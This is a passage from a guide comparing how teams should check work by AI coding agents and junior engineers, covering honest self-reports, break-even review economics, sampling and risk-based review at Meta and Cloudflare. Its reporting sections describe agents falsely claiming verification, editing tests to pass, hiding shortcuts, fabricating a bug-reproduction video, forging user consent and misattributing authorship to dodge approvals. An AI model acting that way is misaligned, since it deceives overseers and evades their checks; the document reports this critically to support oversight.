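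The best clue is the order number, `order_id`, which the function accepts but never uses. If the agent had made the key from that number, every attempt for the same order would have had the same key. Analysis software might flag the unused input, but only as a minor issue that a busy reviewer could dismiss.

A reviewer of the junior's program has to know enough about payments to notice that the key is missing, but the leftover message and the silent failure give them reasons to read carefully. The agent's program includes a key, so the reviewer has to work out what happens to it on the second attempt. An automated test that checks only whether a key is present would reject the junior's program and pass the agent's, although both can charge the customer three times.

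## Whether the worker's own report can be trusted

In the previous section's payment program, the agent wrongly claimed in a comment that the code protected against duplicate charges. Supervisors rely on many such statements in comments, pull request descriptions and end-of-task messages. If a worker reliably reports what they did, what they left undone and where they are unsure, the supervisor can concentrate on the doubtful parts. A false report can be worse than none, because it draws the reviewer's attention away from the mistake.

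### How reports go wrong

Agents sometimes claim to have made checks they never made. Anthropic gives an example in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which is available to the public as Claude Fable 5. A user asked the model to rebuild a workflow that produces a revenue report. The model checked the workflow's structure without running it, then described the result as "verified end-to-end". The user ran it and immediately got an error. In another session, the model reported that one customer's requests could end up using another customer's login details. It had opened a test session to investigate but had done nothing in it.

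An agent can also run the tests but change what they require. Suppose the team's payment test drops the confirmation and then requires exactly one charge. If the agent's code charges twice, the agent could edit the test to accept two charges and truthfully report that every test passes. When Anthropic reviewed the training of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it found cases of edited and deleted tests but did not say how common they were.

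*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when its instructions told it not to. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 45.0% and 37.5%. Models have much less reason to cheat on ordinary tasks, but a team can set an impossible task by accident, for example if two of its tests contradict each other.

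Sometimes the code is fine but the agent hides a shortcut it took. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions were already in the project's files, such as in an earlier change that someone had reverted. In 70.1% of cases, Claude Mythos 5.1 used the existing solution without telling the user, and Opus 5 did so more often. Reusing an existing fix can be sensible, and many engineers wouldn't think to mention it. But if a colleague reverted that fix, the reviewer needs to know so they can find out why.

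The remaining failure is stating a guess as fact. In one of the June examples, a user launched a change and asked Mythos 5 to watch for problems. The model reported "no error signal at all", but it had searched for only one kind of error, while about 77,000 errors of another kind accumulated under different names. When the user discovered the incident, the model first underestimated its size by a factor of about 20. Searching for the other error names would have been quick.

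Even a true report can understate a problem. Anthropic asked models to add a median to a program that analysed users' ages. The program counted people with no recorded age as zero years old. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed this and explained the change. Mythos 5 left the zeros in and called them a "convention", though it mentioned that they lowered the results. A reviewer skimming Mythos 5's report could easily miss that the average age was wrong.

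### Luu's faked reproduction

The programmer Dan Luu describes the most elaborate false report in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. In 2025, he asked OpenAI's Codex to find which commit between two dates had introduced a bug in a user interface. The code had no tests for the feature, so he couldn't use the standard automatic search.

Codex first named a commit from after the second date, which couldn't be right. It then named one or two more that were obviously wrong, and then one that looked plausible. Luu asked it to prove or disprove this last theory, and Codex replied that it had written a test that confirmed the theory.

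Luu asked for a video of the bug in the full program, running in the team's normal browser test environment. Codex said it lacked permission to make one, which was untrue, since it made one when he asked again later. Instead, it offered a video from a browser-automation tool. The video was convincing, showing the feature working before the commit and failing after it.

Luu was still suspicious, so he tried both versions by hand and found that the video was fabricated. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced the expected difference, which the real program didn't show. The next commit Codex named was the right one. Luu says that Codex still saved him a lot of time, and the experience led him to use agents more.

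This was a sensible reaction for this kind of task, because finding the right commit among many is slow, while testing one candidate by hand is fairly quick, so several wrong answers wasted little of Luu's time. If he had asked Codex whether a payment program was safe to release, he might have had no quick way to test the answer, and believing a faked video could have cost customers money. This is a single case with an old model, but it illustrates well how asking for proof can produce a more persuasive falsehood.

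### How often agents misreport their work

Anthropic has published several measurements of how honestly its models describe their work. They differ enormously, mainly because they count different things.

| Measure | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes in which the final report contradicts what the model did | Mythos 5.1 | 0.18% |
| The same | Opus 4.6 | 0.59% |
| Work sessions with work reported as done or verified when it wasn't | Mythos 5 | 1.8% (16 of 886) |
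| Work sessions with an unverified guess stated as fact | Mythos 5 | 4.6% (41 of 886) |
| Summaries that leave out a visible failure | Mythos 5 | 4.6% |
| Leaked answers used without telling the user | Mythos 5.1 | 70.1% |

The first two rates are minimums, because Anthropic designed its detector to flag only clear-cut cases. Both come from training tasks the two models shared, so the fall from 0.59% to 0.18% is probably a real improvement. Most recent models had rates between 0.16% and 0.30%.

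The 886 sessions are more relevant to a supervisor because they were everyday work by Anthropic's staff, using a nearly final version of Mythos 5. An engineer who runs ten sessions a day would get a false claim that a task was finished about once a week, and a guess stated as fact about every other day. The true rates may be higher, because Anthropic used Claude to search the records, and Claude would have difficulty recognising a false claim that nobody discovered during the session.

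Neither of these figures covers cases where the work has gone wrong, which is when an honest report matters most. Anthropic's test of code summaries comes closer. The model receives the record of a coding session containing a clear failure, such as failing tests, a missing feature or a design decision that nobody approved, and must write a status report or pull request description. Some requests begin by praising the work. Anthropic chose sessions in which an earlier model had misled the user, which makes a dishonest summary more likely. A summary counts as dishonest if it doesn't mention the failure.

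Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's analysis of the June system card, gives the dishonesty rate as 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and 20 of them end with a visible failure. At the older rate, 13 of the 20 failures go unmentioned, so a supervisor sees 93 reports without a warning, and 14% of those omit a failure. At the newer rate, about one failure goes unmentioned, and only about 1% of the reports without a warning are misleading. If that improvement carries over to real work, a report without a warning is far more trustworthy from a 2026 model than from the previous generation.

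It probably carries over only in part. Anthropic acknowledges that the test sessions were shorter than the real ones in which it had seen similar failures. The failures in the test sessions were also visible in the record, whereas an agent that generates a new idempotency key for every attempt may have no sign that anything is wrong, and so be unable to disclose the mistake.

Anthropic also runs a broader audit, in which one AI model puts another through simulated situations and a judge model scores the result. The September audit had about 4,100 sessions per model. One score covers false claims that a task is complete, successful or verified. Mythos 5.1 did better on this than earlier models, but the scores are useful mainly for comparing models and can't be converted into a rate of false claims in everyday work.

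Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the November system card for Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read a model's internal state, Anthropic found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Evidence from real work sessions therefore deserves more weight than audit scores, even though there is less of it.

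All of these figures come from one company's measurements of its own models. The rates may differ for other developers' agents.

### When admitting a shortcut is costly

Penalising shortcuts can make them harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the problem was much smaller than before. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

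A supervisor instructs the model rather than training it, so the finding doesn't apply directly, but Anthropic has tested how instructions affect reporting. It gave models problems to solve using its internal systems, where they could come across leaked answers. When the instructions described using leaked information as "cheating", every Claude model tested became less likely to mention having used it. Even when the instructions explicitly asked for reports of leaks, Mythos 5 didn't provide them in around a quarter of the episodes in which it had seen one.

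The models admitted to it in the vast majority of cases when asked directly afterwards. So it's worth taking a few seconds to ask an agent a specific question once it has finished, such as which tests it ran on the final version or whether it changed any existing tests. This isn't a complete safeguard, because Codex produced a fake video when Luu challenged it.

### Confidence and calibration

Supervisors also need to know how sure the worker is. Suppose a well-calibrated agent, whose stated confidence matches its success rate, submits 100 changes and marks 60 as 95% certain to be correct and 40 as 80% certain. Then 3 of the first group and 8 of the second contain a mistake. A reviewer with time for only 40 changes can find up to 8 of the 11 mistakes by reading the less certain group.

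Now suppose the agent is overconfident, and only 80% of the changes marked 95% certain are right. Twelve of them contain a mistake, and the reviewer reads none of those twelve. The labels are then useless, because the reviewer would find just as many mistakes by reading 40 changes at random.

The system cards contain little direct evidence on calibration of this kind, because most of their tests don't require a model to estimate the chance that its work is correct. AA-Omniscience provides an indirect measure. It tests models on factual questions across 41 topics, which they must answer from memory or decline. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's share of correct answers exceeded its share of incorrect ones by 49 percentage points, and Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model answered 93% of the questions. It therefore got about 71% of the questions right and 22% wrong, so nearly a quarter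 of the answers it gave were incorrect. The questions are difficult, and an agent at work can usually look things up, but a well-calibrated model would have declined more questions or expressed more doubt.

An AI's report on its own work can also be unreliable in technical tasks. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from Opus 5's training. The clearest concern was confident final answers that the model's own reasoning didn't support, mostly in mathematics. In one episode, the model had to solve a puzzle about folding a flat shape into a cube. In its reasoning, it chose option B because that was the usual answer to such puzzles. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, as though it had worked this out.

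Staff and outside users who tried Opus 5 before its release complained that it invented data and made overconfident claims that it later retracted. Yet the model got a nearly perfect score on Anthropic's overconfidence test, in which a colleague supplies a faulty command for an unfamiliar tool and the model should read the documentation before running anything similar. Mowshowitz argues that, given the complaints, such a high score implies a problem with the test. The test only covers whether a model checks the documentation first, and a model can learn to do this without becoming more careful about its other claims.

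Anthropic's newest model still has this problem. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding, from an exercise with scientific experts, that Mythos 5.2 was poorly calibrated about how new an idea was and which technical details mattered. We would expect an experienced colleague to judge both well. A junior engineer often couldn't, but might be less confident in those judgments.

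### How juniors report their own work

People are also poor judges of their own work, and beginners may be worse than most. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested students on logic, grammar and humour. The bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Part of this gap is a statistical effect, since someone near the bottom of a ranking has far more room to guess too high than too low. The students were also ranking themselves against others, which is different from judging whether a piece of code works.

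There is less evidence from real workplaces. Begel and Simon (2008), in *Struggles of New College Graduates in Their First Software Development Job*, observed eight recent graduates at Microsoft for a total of 85 hours. Communication was one of the common problems that got them stuck, and some put off asking for help because they didn't want to look incompetent. Managers may therefore have to encourage juniors to come to them when stuck, as Dropbox expects juniors to do.

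Nobody appears to have counted how often junior engineers claim to have run tests that they didn't run, so there is no human figure to compare with Mythos 5's 1.8%. Deliberate fabrication is probably rarer among juniors. Luu remarks that agents do things that a manager would immediately fire a person for, and a junior who faked a video would know this. But fear of being fired also gives people a reason to keep quiet about problems, much as the misplaced penalty led Google's model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

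If this is right, managers need to check on juniors and agents differently. A junior who is having trouble is more likely to go quiet, and the manager can find out by asking how the work is going before it is due. An agent that is having trouble is more likely to finish quickly and report that everything works, so the manager needs a way to test that claim. Colleagues also get better at interpreting a junior's reports as they learn who always sounds worried and who never does, whereas an update to the model can change an agent's habits overnight.

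### Evidence that is hard to fake

Requiring an agent to attach evidence can reduce the need to trust it, but how much depends on who controls the evidence. An agent can write that the tests passed whether or not they did. Pasted output looks better, but Anthropic found cases in Opus 5's training where the model had invented the output of programs it never ran. Luu's video compared the program before and after the commit, as good evidence should, but it was worthless because Codex had built the environment in which it was recorded.

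Evidence is much harder to fake if it comes from a system the agent can't alter. If the team's own server runs the tests on the submitted code, the agent can't invent the result. It may still have weakened the tests, but a reviewer who reads the test changes in the pull request can see that. A test that someone else wrote before the work began is better still, as long as the agent can't edit it.

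Approvals need the same protection. In one case in the September system card, a check required the user's explicit consent before anything was deleted, and the public version of Mythos 5.1 got past it by supplying a quotation the user had never written. In a June case, Mythos 5 tried to record a person as the author of its code, because code written by an agent needed two approvals instead of one. A permission check stopped it. Anthropic found that such attempts to get around restrictions were rare, at fewer than one in 10,000 of the model responses it monitored, but recording approvals directly from the person's own account removes the opportunity to fake them.

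Genuine evidence can also be out of date. In one of the June sessions, Mythos 5 described a pull request as verified by that night's run, even though it had changed the code since the run. The user had to press it to test the final version. A test result should therefore identify the exact version of the code tested, as automated checks on pull requests normally do.

For the payment task, the best evidence would be a record kept by the payment company, because the agent can't edit it. Many such companies offer a test mode, in which the team can submit a purchase, discard the confirmation and let the program retry. The company's list of transactions should then contain only one charge for that order. A reviewer can read that list faster than they can work out where the program creates its key.

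## Deciding how much to check

Reading the payment company's list of transactions takes a reviewer a few minutes and may prevent a double charge, so it is easy to justify. Many checks take longer and find less. To decide whether a check is worthwhile, a team has to compare the time and money it takes with the losses it is likely to prevent.

### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the worker's error rate, *d* the detection rate of the check, *L* the loss from a mistake that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of checking one change. Without the check, the average loss per change is *p* × *L*. With it, a share *p* × (1 − *d*) of changes still contain a mistake, so the average cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The second figure is lower than the first when

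*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The break-even error rate is therefore *c* / (*d* × *L*). The check saves money only if the worker makes mistakes more often than this.

Manufacturers have used a version of this rule for decades. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's blog, describes the version that the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. Deming divided the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts is above the result, the factory should inspect every part, and otherwise none. His version has no *d* because it assumes that inspection finds every defect. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists another assumption, that a defective part always makes the finished product fail its final test. This assumption doesn't hold for software, where a faulty change can pass every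 test and stay in use for years.

*L* is the hardest number to estimate. According to Michel Baudin's blog, most of the cost of a defect is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to price. The other numbers are easier to collect. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends recording error rates, review time and false acceptances (faulty work that passed a check), which give a team rough values for *p*, *c* and *d*.

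### The payment change, with prices

As an illustration, suppose that reviewing the payment change costs $100 of an engineer's time and finds 60% of serious mistakes, and that a missed mistake costs the shop $5,000 in refunds, complaints and repairs. The break-even error rate is 100 / (0.6 × 5,000), or 3.3%. Suppose also that 12% of the junior engineer's changes contain a serious mistake, compared with 8% of the agent's.

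| Per change | Junior | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 12% | 8% |
| Average loss with no check | $600 | $400 |
| Loss prevented by a $100 review | $360 | $240 |
| Saving after paying for the review | $260 | $140 |
| Remaining error rate after review and repair | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Loss prevented by a second check that finds half of the rest | $120 | $80 |

The agent's and the junior's error rates are both well above the break-even rate of 3.3%, so the team should review both. It doesn't need to know either rate precisely or settle which worker is more reliable. Review would still be worthwhile if the agent's true error rate were 5%. The agent's mistakes may be harder to spot than the junior's, but if review found only 40% of them, the break-even rate would be 5%, still below the agent's estimated rate.

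A second $100 check on the agent's work prevents an average loss of only $80, so it isn't worth doing. On the junior's work it prevents $120, so it is barely worth doing. The difference between the two workers therefore matters here, but the cost of a missed mistake matters far more. If a missed mistake costs $50,000, the second check on the agent's work prevents an average loss of $800 and is clearly worthwhile. A third check that again found half of the remaining mistakes would prevent $400, and a fourth $200.

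Those later figures are probably too optimistic, because mistakes that survive one check are often ones that similar checks also miss. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a checker that is wrong 2% of the time in ordinary cases, but can be wrong half the time, or always, when it shares a weakness with the AI workers. If two reviewers believe that every payment attempt needs a new idempotency key, the second review will cost another $100 and miss the same mistake. A test that drops the confirmation could still catch it, because the result doesn't depend on what either reviewer believes.

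### What the rule leaves out

The value of a review also depends on repairing the mistakes it finds. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes the cost of redoing the work and the chance that the second version also fails. Suppose a repair costs $500 and works 90% of the time. Each mistake found then saves 0.9 × $5,000 − $500, or $4,000, and reviewing the agent's change saves $92 after costs instead of $140. If the team would have to repair the mistake later anyway, only the difference between the early and late repair costs should count. False alarms also add to the cost, because someone has to investigate them.

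The rule treats all mistakes as equally expensive. An average loss of $5,000 could mean that 99 mistakes in 100 cost $1,000 each and the other costs $401,000. A review that found 60% of the small mistakes and none of the large ones would then prevent an average loss of about $48 per agent change, less than half of what the review costs. Teams should estimate the detection rate separately for the mistakes they fear most.

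Reviews also teach people, a benefit the rule leaves out. Suppose a reviewer explains to the junior why a retry must reuse its key, and the junior's error rate falls from 12% to 11% over the next 100 changes. The explanation saves about $2,000, even if the team still reviews every change. An agent may not benefit in the same way unless the team adds the lesson to its instructions.

A better worker can cause more harm under this rule. At an error rate of 3.4%, the team reviews everything, and 1.4% of changes still contain a mistake afterwards. At 3.2%, the team reviews nothing, so mistakes remain in all 3.2% of changes. Huang and colleagues find similar jumps in their model, where tiny differences in how well people can check AI work lead them to behave very differently. The team's average costs hardly change when it stops reviewing, because the money it saves on reviews offsets the extra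 losses. But if the shop's customers bear some of the losses and the team leaves those out of *L*, the switch makes customers worse off.

The same problem arises inside a company when the reviewer doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose a missed mistake costs the shop $5,000 but means only an unpleasant afternoon for the reviewer, who would pay $1,000 to avoid it. If the review takes $100 worth of their effort, their break-even rate is 16.7%. They would skip the review for both workers, even though the shop would lose money. Huang and colleagues show that this can happen even when no one is lazy or overestimates the AI.

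When the stakes are very high, the best choice may be to leave the program unchanged. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which analyses when an AI agent should act on stored information, finds that the value of an imperfect check can rise with the stakes and then collapse. Suppose the payment change is worth $3,000 to the shop, and a mistake would cost $200,000. After one review of the agent's version, the expected loss is still $6,400. A second check that finds half of the remaining mistakes reduces this to $3,200, still more than the change is worth. Unless the team has a much stronger check, it should accept the failed sales.

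### More work means more mistakes

An agent can have a lower error rate than a junior engineer and still give the team more mistakes to deal with, because it submits more changes. If the junior submits 10 changes a week and the agent submits 60, then on average 1.2 of the junior's changes and 4.8 of the agent's contain a serious mistake. Reviewing all 70 changes reduces the weekly total from 6.0 to 2.4, of which 1.9 come from the agent.

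This doesn't make the agent a worse worker, since it also produces six times as many changes. But a team can switch to a more reliable worker, keep the same review process, and end up with more faults in its program. It may also have more changes than it can review. At Meta, the number of changes per developer grew by 51% in a year, and the average change roughly doubled in length. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

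Suppose the team has time for only 40 reviews a week. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* shows that when all checks cost the same, the best policy is to start with the group where a check is expected to remove the most error, and to choose at random within the last group if there isn't time to check all of it. With equal stakes, the team should review all ten of the junior's changes, which prevents $360 of losses per review, and a random 30 of the agent's, which prevents $240 per review. About 3.8 mistakes a week would then get through, instead of 2.4.

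The team would do better to sort the changes by how much damage they could cause. If 20 of the agent's changes affect only documentation, and a mistake there costs $200, reviewing one prevents less than $10 of losses. The team can skip those reviews and spend the time on payment code. It can also ask the agent to submit fewer changes. Merging one of the agent's payment changes without review costs the shop $400 on average, so a change worth less than that should wait until someone has time to read it.

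### Checking a sample

If the agent's changes all carry the same risk, Deming's rule is to review all of them or none. Each review saves $140 after costs, so reviewing only half of the changes would give up half of the savings. If each review lost money, reviewing half would still waste half as much as reviewing them all.

Factories often inspect a random sample from a batch and accept or reject the whole batch based on the result. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains that the US military first used this method on bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so testing them all would have left none to use. Sampling also makes sense when inspecting everything would take too long or cost too much.

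Checking a sample gives weak protection against individual mistakes. If five of the agent's 60 changes are faulty and a reviewer reads ten at random, the reviewer has a 39% chance of picking none of the faulty ones. Even a reviewer who finds one may leave four others in the batch. In a more extreme example from Michel Baudin's blog, a supplier has delivered a million parts with only three defects. Inspecting 260 of the next 1,000 parts raises the chance of a defect-free delivery only from 99.6% to 99.7%.

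Sampling is more useful for noticing that a worker's error rate has changed. Suppose a new version of the model raises the share of documentation changes that are faulty from 2% to 20%. A reviewer who reads ten documentation changes a week and spots 60% of the faulty ones has a 72% chance of finding at least one in the first week, compared with 11% in a week before the update. The team can then inspect every change until it knows what went wrong.

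The sample must be random, though, and people left to themselves tend to read whatever is easiest. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes customers who received an agent's 2,500-word explanation of an old program. They looked at the first 10 to 20 lines, found them correct and assumed the rest was too. But the parts that are easiest to verify are usually the easiest for the model to get right. The article recommends splitting such a document into separate claims that an expert can confirm or correct. A team can then pick claims at random and calculate an error rate.

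A quick, cheap check can help decide which changes need an expensive one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives a rule with two thresholds. Suppose a full check costs $100 and is always right, accepting a faulty change costs $5,000, and sending back a good change wastes $500. If the cheap check puts the chance that a change is correct above 98%, the team should accept it. If the chance is below 20%, the team should send the change back without a full check. Anything in between should get the full check. The 98% threshold matches Deming's rule, because 100 / 5,000 is 2%. The rule depends on an accurate estimate of the chance that a change is correct, so an overconfident agent shouldn't supply it.

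### What a clean record proves

A worker who hasn't made a mistake for a while may still need checking. An agent with an 8% error rate has a 19% chance of getting 20 tasks right in a row, and a junior engineer with a 12% error rate has an 8% chance.

If a worker's true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut for surgeons estimating the risk of a complication they have never seen, which is that for more than 30 cases the upper limit is about 3/*n*. After 30 correct tasks in a row, the error rate could still be about 10%. It takes about 90 to bring the limit down to the 3.3% break-even rate in the payment example.

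The junior would need nine weeks to complete 90 tasks, and the agent would need a week and a half. If a missed mistake costs $50,000, the break-even rate is 0.33%, and the worker needs to complete about 900 tasks without a mistake. That would take the junior 90 weeks, and by then they would probably have too much experience to count as a junior. It would take the agent 15 weeks, and its developer might well have replaced the model by then.

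The upper limit is deliberately cautious. Laplace's rule of succession, which Michel Baudin's blog applies to suppliers, gives a best estimate instead. After *n* clean tasks, the estimated chance that the next one is faulty is 1/(*n* + 2), which falls below 3.3% after only 29 clean tasks and is about 1.1% after 90. But the rule assumes that every error rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely at the start, which is unreasonable for an agent that has already made mistakes. If the agent got 8 of its first 100 tasks wrong, it would need another 140 clean ones to bring its overall rate down to 3.3%.

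The absence of complaints also doesn't show that a task was free of mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises people reading that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a review finds only 60% of mistakes, 90 tasks that passed review are compatible with an error rate as high as about 5.6%. The worker would need about 150 such tasks to bring that limit below 3.3%. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) similarly warns that a set of tests with no critical failures doesn't prove that an AI product can't fail critically.

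The 3/*n* rule works only if the past tasks resemble the next one. Suppose 80 of an agent's 90 clean tasks were documentation and ten were payment changes. Ten clean payment changes are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, and the team learns almost nothing about payments from the documentation tasks. The tasks should also be reasonably independent. If the agent copied one correct solution into 90 similar files, the team has seen it make only one good decision.

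The worker must stay the same too. A new model, harness or set of instructions can change an agent's error rate, so the count should start again, although a good record with the previous version is some reason for optimism. Juniors change more gradually and usually for the better, but one who moves to an unfamiliar part of the program also needs a new count. Papadakis, who tested Deming's rule on several manufacturing cases, notes that it likewise applies only while continuous monitoring shows that the process is stable. In several of those cases, the factory never improved its process enough to stop inspecting every part.

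### Risk-based review at Meta and Cloudflare

Meta has published unusually detailed rules for deciding which changes a person must review. A model estimates the risk that each change will cause an incident, meaning a failure in the live service. Its designers describe a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If a score predicted the agent's mistakes equally well, the six riskiest of its 60 weekly changes would contain 2.9 of the 4.8 mistakes. Reviewing those six would cost $600 and prevent $8,640 of losses, a net gain of $8,040. Reviewing the other 54, which would have an error rate of 3.6%, would cost $5,400 and prevent $5,760 of losses, a net gain of $360.

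For changes written by AI, Meta applies these rules to each "runbook", a prepared set of instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. According to Adams and colleagues, a runbook's changes can skip human review only under these conditions:

- Over the past 60 days, the runbook has caused no incidents, has had few reverts and rejections, and has merged a minimum number of changes.
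- The change is among the 20% with the lowest risk scores, or the lowest 50% for runbooks with a strong record.
- An AI reviewer finds only safe kinds of edit and rates its confidence at 8 or more out of 10.
- The change doesn't affect excluded areas, such as code that falls under financial reporting law.
- The runbook stays within a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes.

Keeping a record for each runbook largely solves the problem of dissimilar tasks. The minimum number of changes matters because 60 days without an incident is stronger evidence when more changes were merged. A runbook with ten merged changes a day would have 600 clean changes and an upper limit of 0.5% on its incident rate. One with 2,000 a day would have 120,000 and a limit of 0.0025%.

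Engineers' own changes can skip review too, but by default only if their scores are in the lowest 5%. Interns must also have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. So Meta gives a proven runbook more freedom on its one task than it gives an experienced engineer, which is reasonable because the engineer's next change could be almost anything.

Meta has used the system on more than 535,000 changes, which were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. The system selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so we would expect lower rates anyway. To find out what human review would have added, Meta would have to send a random sample of the eligible changes to a reviewer and compare the results.

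In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report a randomised trial at Meta of more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. Some changes got an additional recommended reviewer and a warning if the author tried to merge without approval. This raised the share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%. The result supports giving extra attention to the riskiest work, although a lower risk score doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents.

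Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses simpler rules to decide how much AI review a change gets. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that changes of up to 10 lines get the lightest review and those of more than 100 lines get the fullest. Changes to security-sensitive files get the full review whatever their size. That exception is essential because size is a poor guide to harm. The junior's faulty payment function, for example, was six lines long. A shop that copied these rules should add its payment code to the list of sensitive files.

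sysdesign-wiki reports that even Cloudflare's full AI review costs an average of $1.68. At that price, a check that found one mistake in ten would break even at an error rate of 0.34% in the payment example, not counting the time people spend on its comments. A team can therefore run cheap automated checks on nearly everything and focus on the harder decision of where to spend its engineers' time.

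Some companies may prefer to base the amount of checking on who wrote the change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times, reports that after a series of outages Amazon began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement. A rule like this would be simple to enforce, but it depends only on who is likely to make a mistake. A senior engineer would have to approve a junior's spelling correction, while a senior engineer's change to the payment code would need no extra approval.

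### Matching the check to the work

According to NIST, Dodge, one of the founders of acceptance sampling, wrote in 1942 that inspection should increase with the importance of what is being inspected and decrease as its quality record improves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds two characteristics that matter when handing over a task: whether the result can be reversed and how easily someone can verify it. In the break-even rule, greater harm raises *L*, easy reversal lowers it, and easy checking lowers *c* or raises *d*.

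A change that is easy to undo can sometimes be reviewed less thoroughly. In the trial at Meta, whoever wrote a change could clear its high-risk warning by adding a plan for withdrawing it safely. This works well for a broken page layout, which the team can fix by reverting the code. It works less well for double charges, and not at all for leaked personal data.

Osmani would also consider how long the code will last and how many people have to understand it. A prototype that its author will delete next week needs little review, even if badly written. The same code in a program that ten people will maintain for years deserves a careful reading, because every later change will depend on it.

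The levels below are suggestions for a worker, human or AI, with an error rate around 10% and no long record on the task. Teams with their own figures should use those instead.

| Work | Harm from a mistake | Can the team undo it? | Ease of checking | Level of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype with no real users or data | Very low | Yes, by deleting it | Easy: run it | The person who asked for it tries it out |
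| Internal documentation | Low | Yes | Easy, if the reader knows the subject | Automated checks, plus a random sample each week |
| Renaming something throughout a program | Low to moderate | Yes, by reverting | Easy: tests and a text search | Tests on every change; a person reads a random sample |
| Ordinary feature or bug fix | Moderate | Usually | Moderate | Tests and one reviewer for every change |
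| Analysis behind a business decision | Moderate to high | Not once people have acted on it | Hard | A second person repeats the main calculations from the original data |
| Retrying card payments | High | Only partly, through refunds | Moderate, with the payment company's test mode | A test with a lost confirmation, review by an owner of the payment code, and a release to a few customers first |
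| Login and access rights | Very high | No, if data leaks | Hard | Automated security checks and two reviewers, including a security specialist |
| Permanently deleting customer records | Very high | Only from a backup | Moderate, on a copy of the data | A tested backup, a trial run on a copy, and two people's approval before the real deletion |

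## Ways of checking and what each one catches

The detection rate in the break-even rule depends on which check a team uses and what kind of mistake the check is meant to find. It usually makes sense to run quick automatic checks first and have a person read the work last, so that engineers don't spend time on faults a machine could have found in seconds. The same order suits a junior engineer's work and an agent's, although an agent can run most of the automatic checks many times before anyone looks at the result.

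### Agreeing what counts as correct

Checking starts before there is any code, when someone writes down what the change must do, what it must leave alone, and what should happen in unusual conditions. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software*, Osmani gives the example of instructing an agent to implement only the stated requirements, leave billing code and existing tests alone, run three named checks, stop if one of them can't run, and list the remaining risks. In the payment task, it would help a great deal to add that an order must never produce more than one charge, even if the confirmation is lost.

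*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that without a written requirement, a reviewer can compare the code only with itself. Code that retries with a new key each time is internally consistent, so a reviewer can't tell from it that the shop wanted something else. Writing the requirement down mainly prevents people and agents from solving the wrong problem. It has no detection rate, because the mistakes it prevents never appear, and it doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought to write down.

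### Automatic analysis and existing tests

Analysis software flags suspicious patterns without running the code. It is fast and consistent, but it doesn't take into account what the program is for. Its detection rate depends on which patterns it includes and how many false alarms the team will tolerate, so there is no useful general figure.

Existing tests show whether a change has broken something that used to work. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a system that automatically formats, builds and tests an agent's code, and blocks the pull request if any step fails. The agent can start these checks but has no information about how they work. Spotify worries most about changes that pass every check but still do the wrong thing, because they are hard to spot when an agent is changing thousands of programs.

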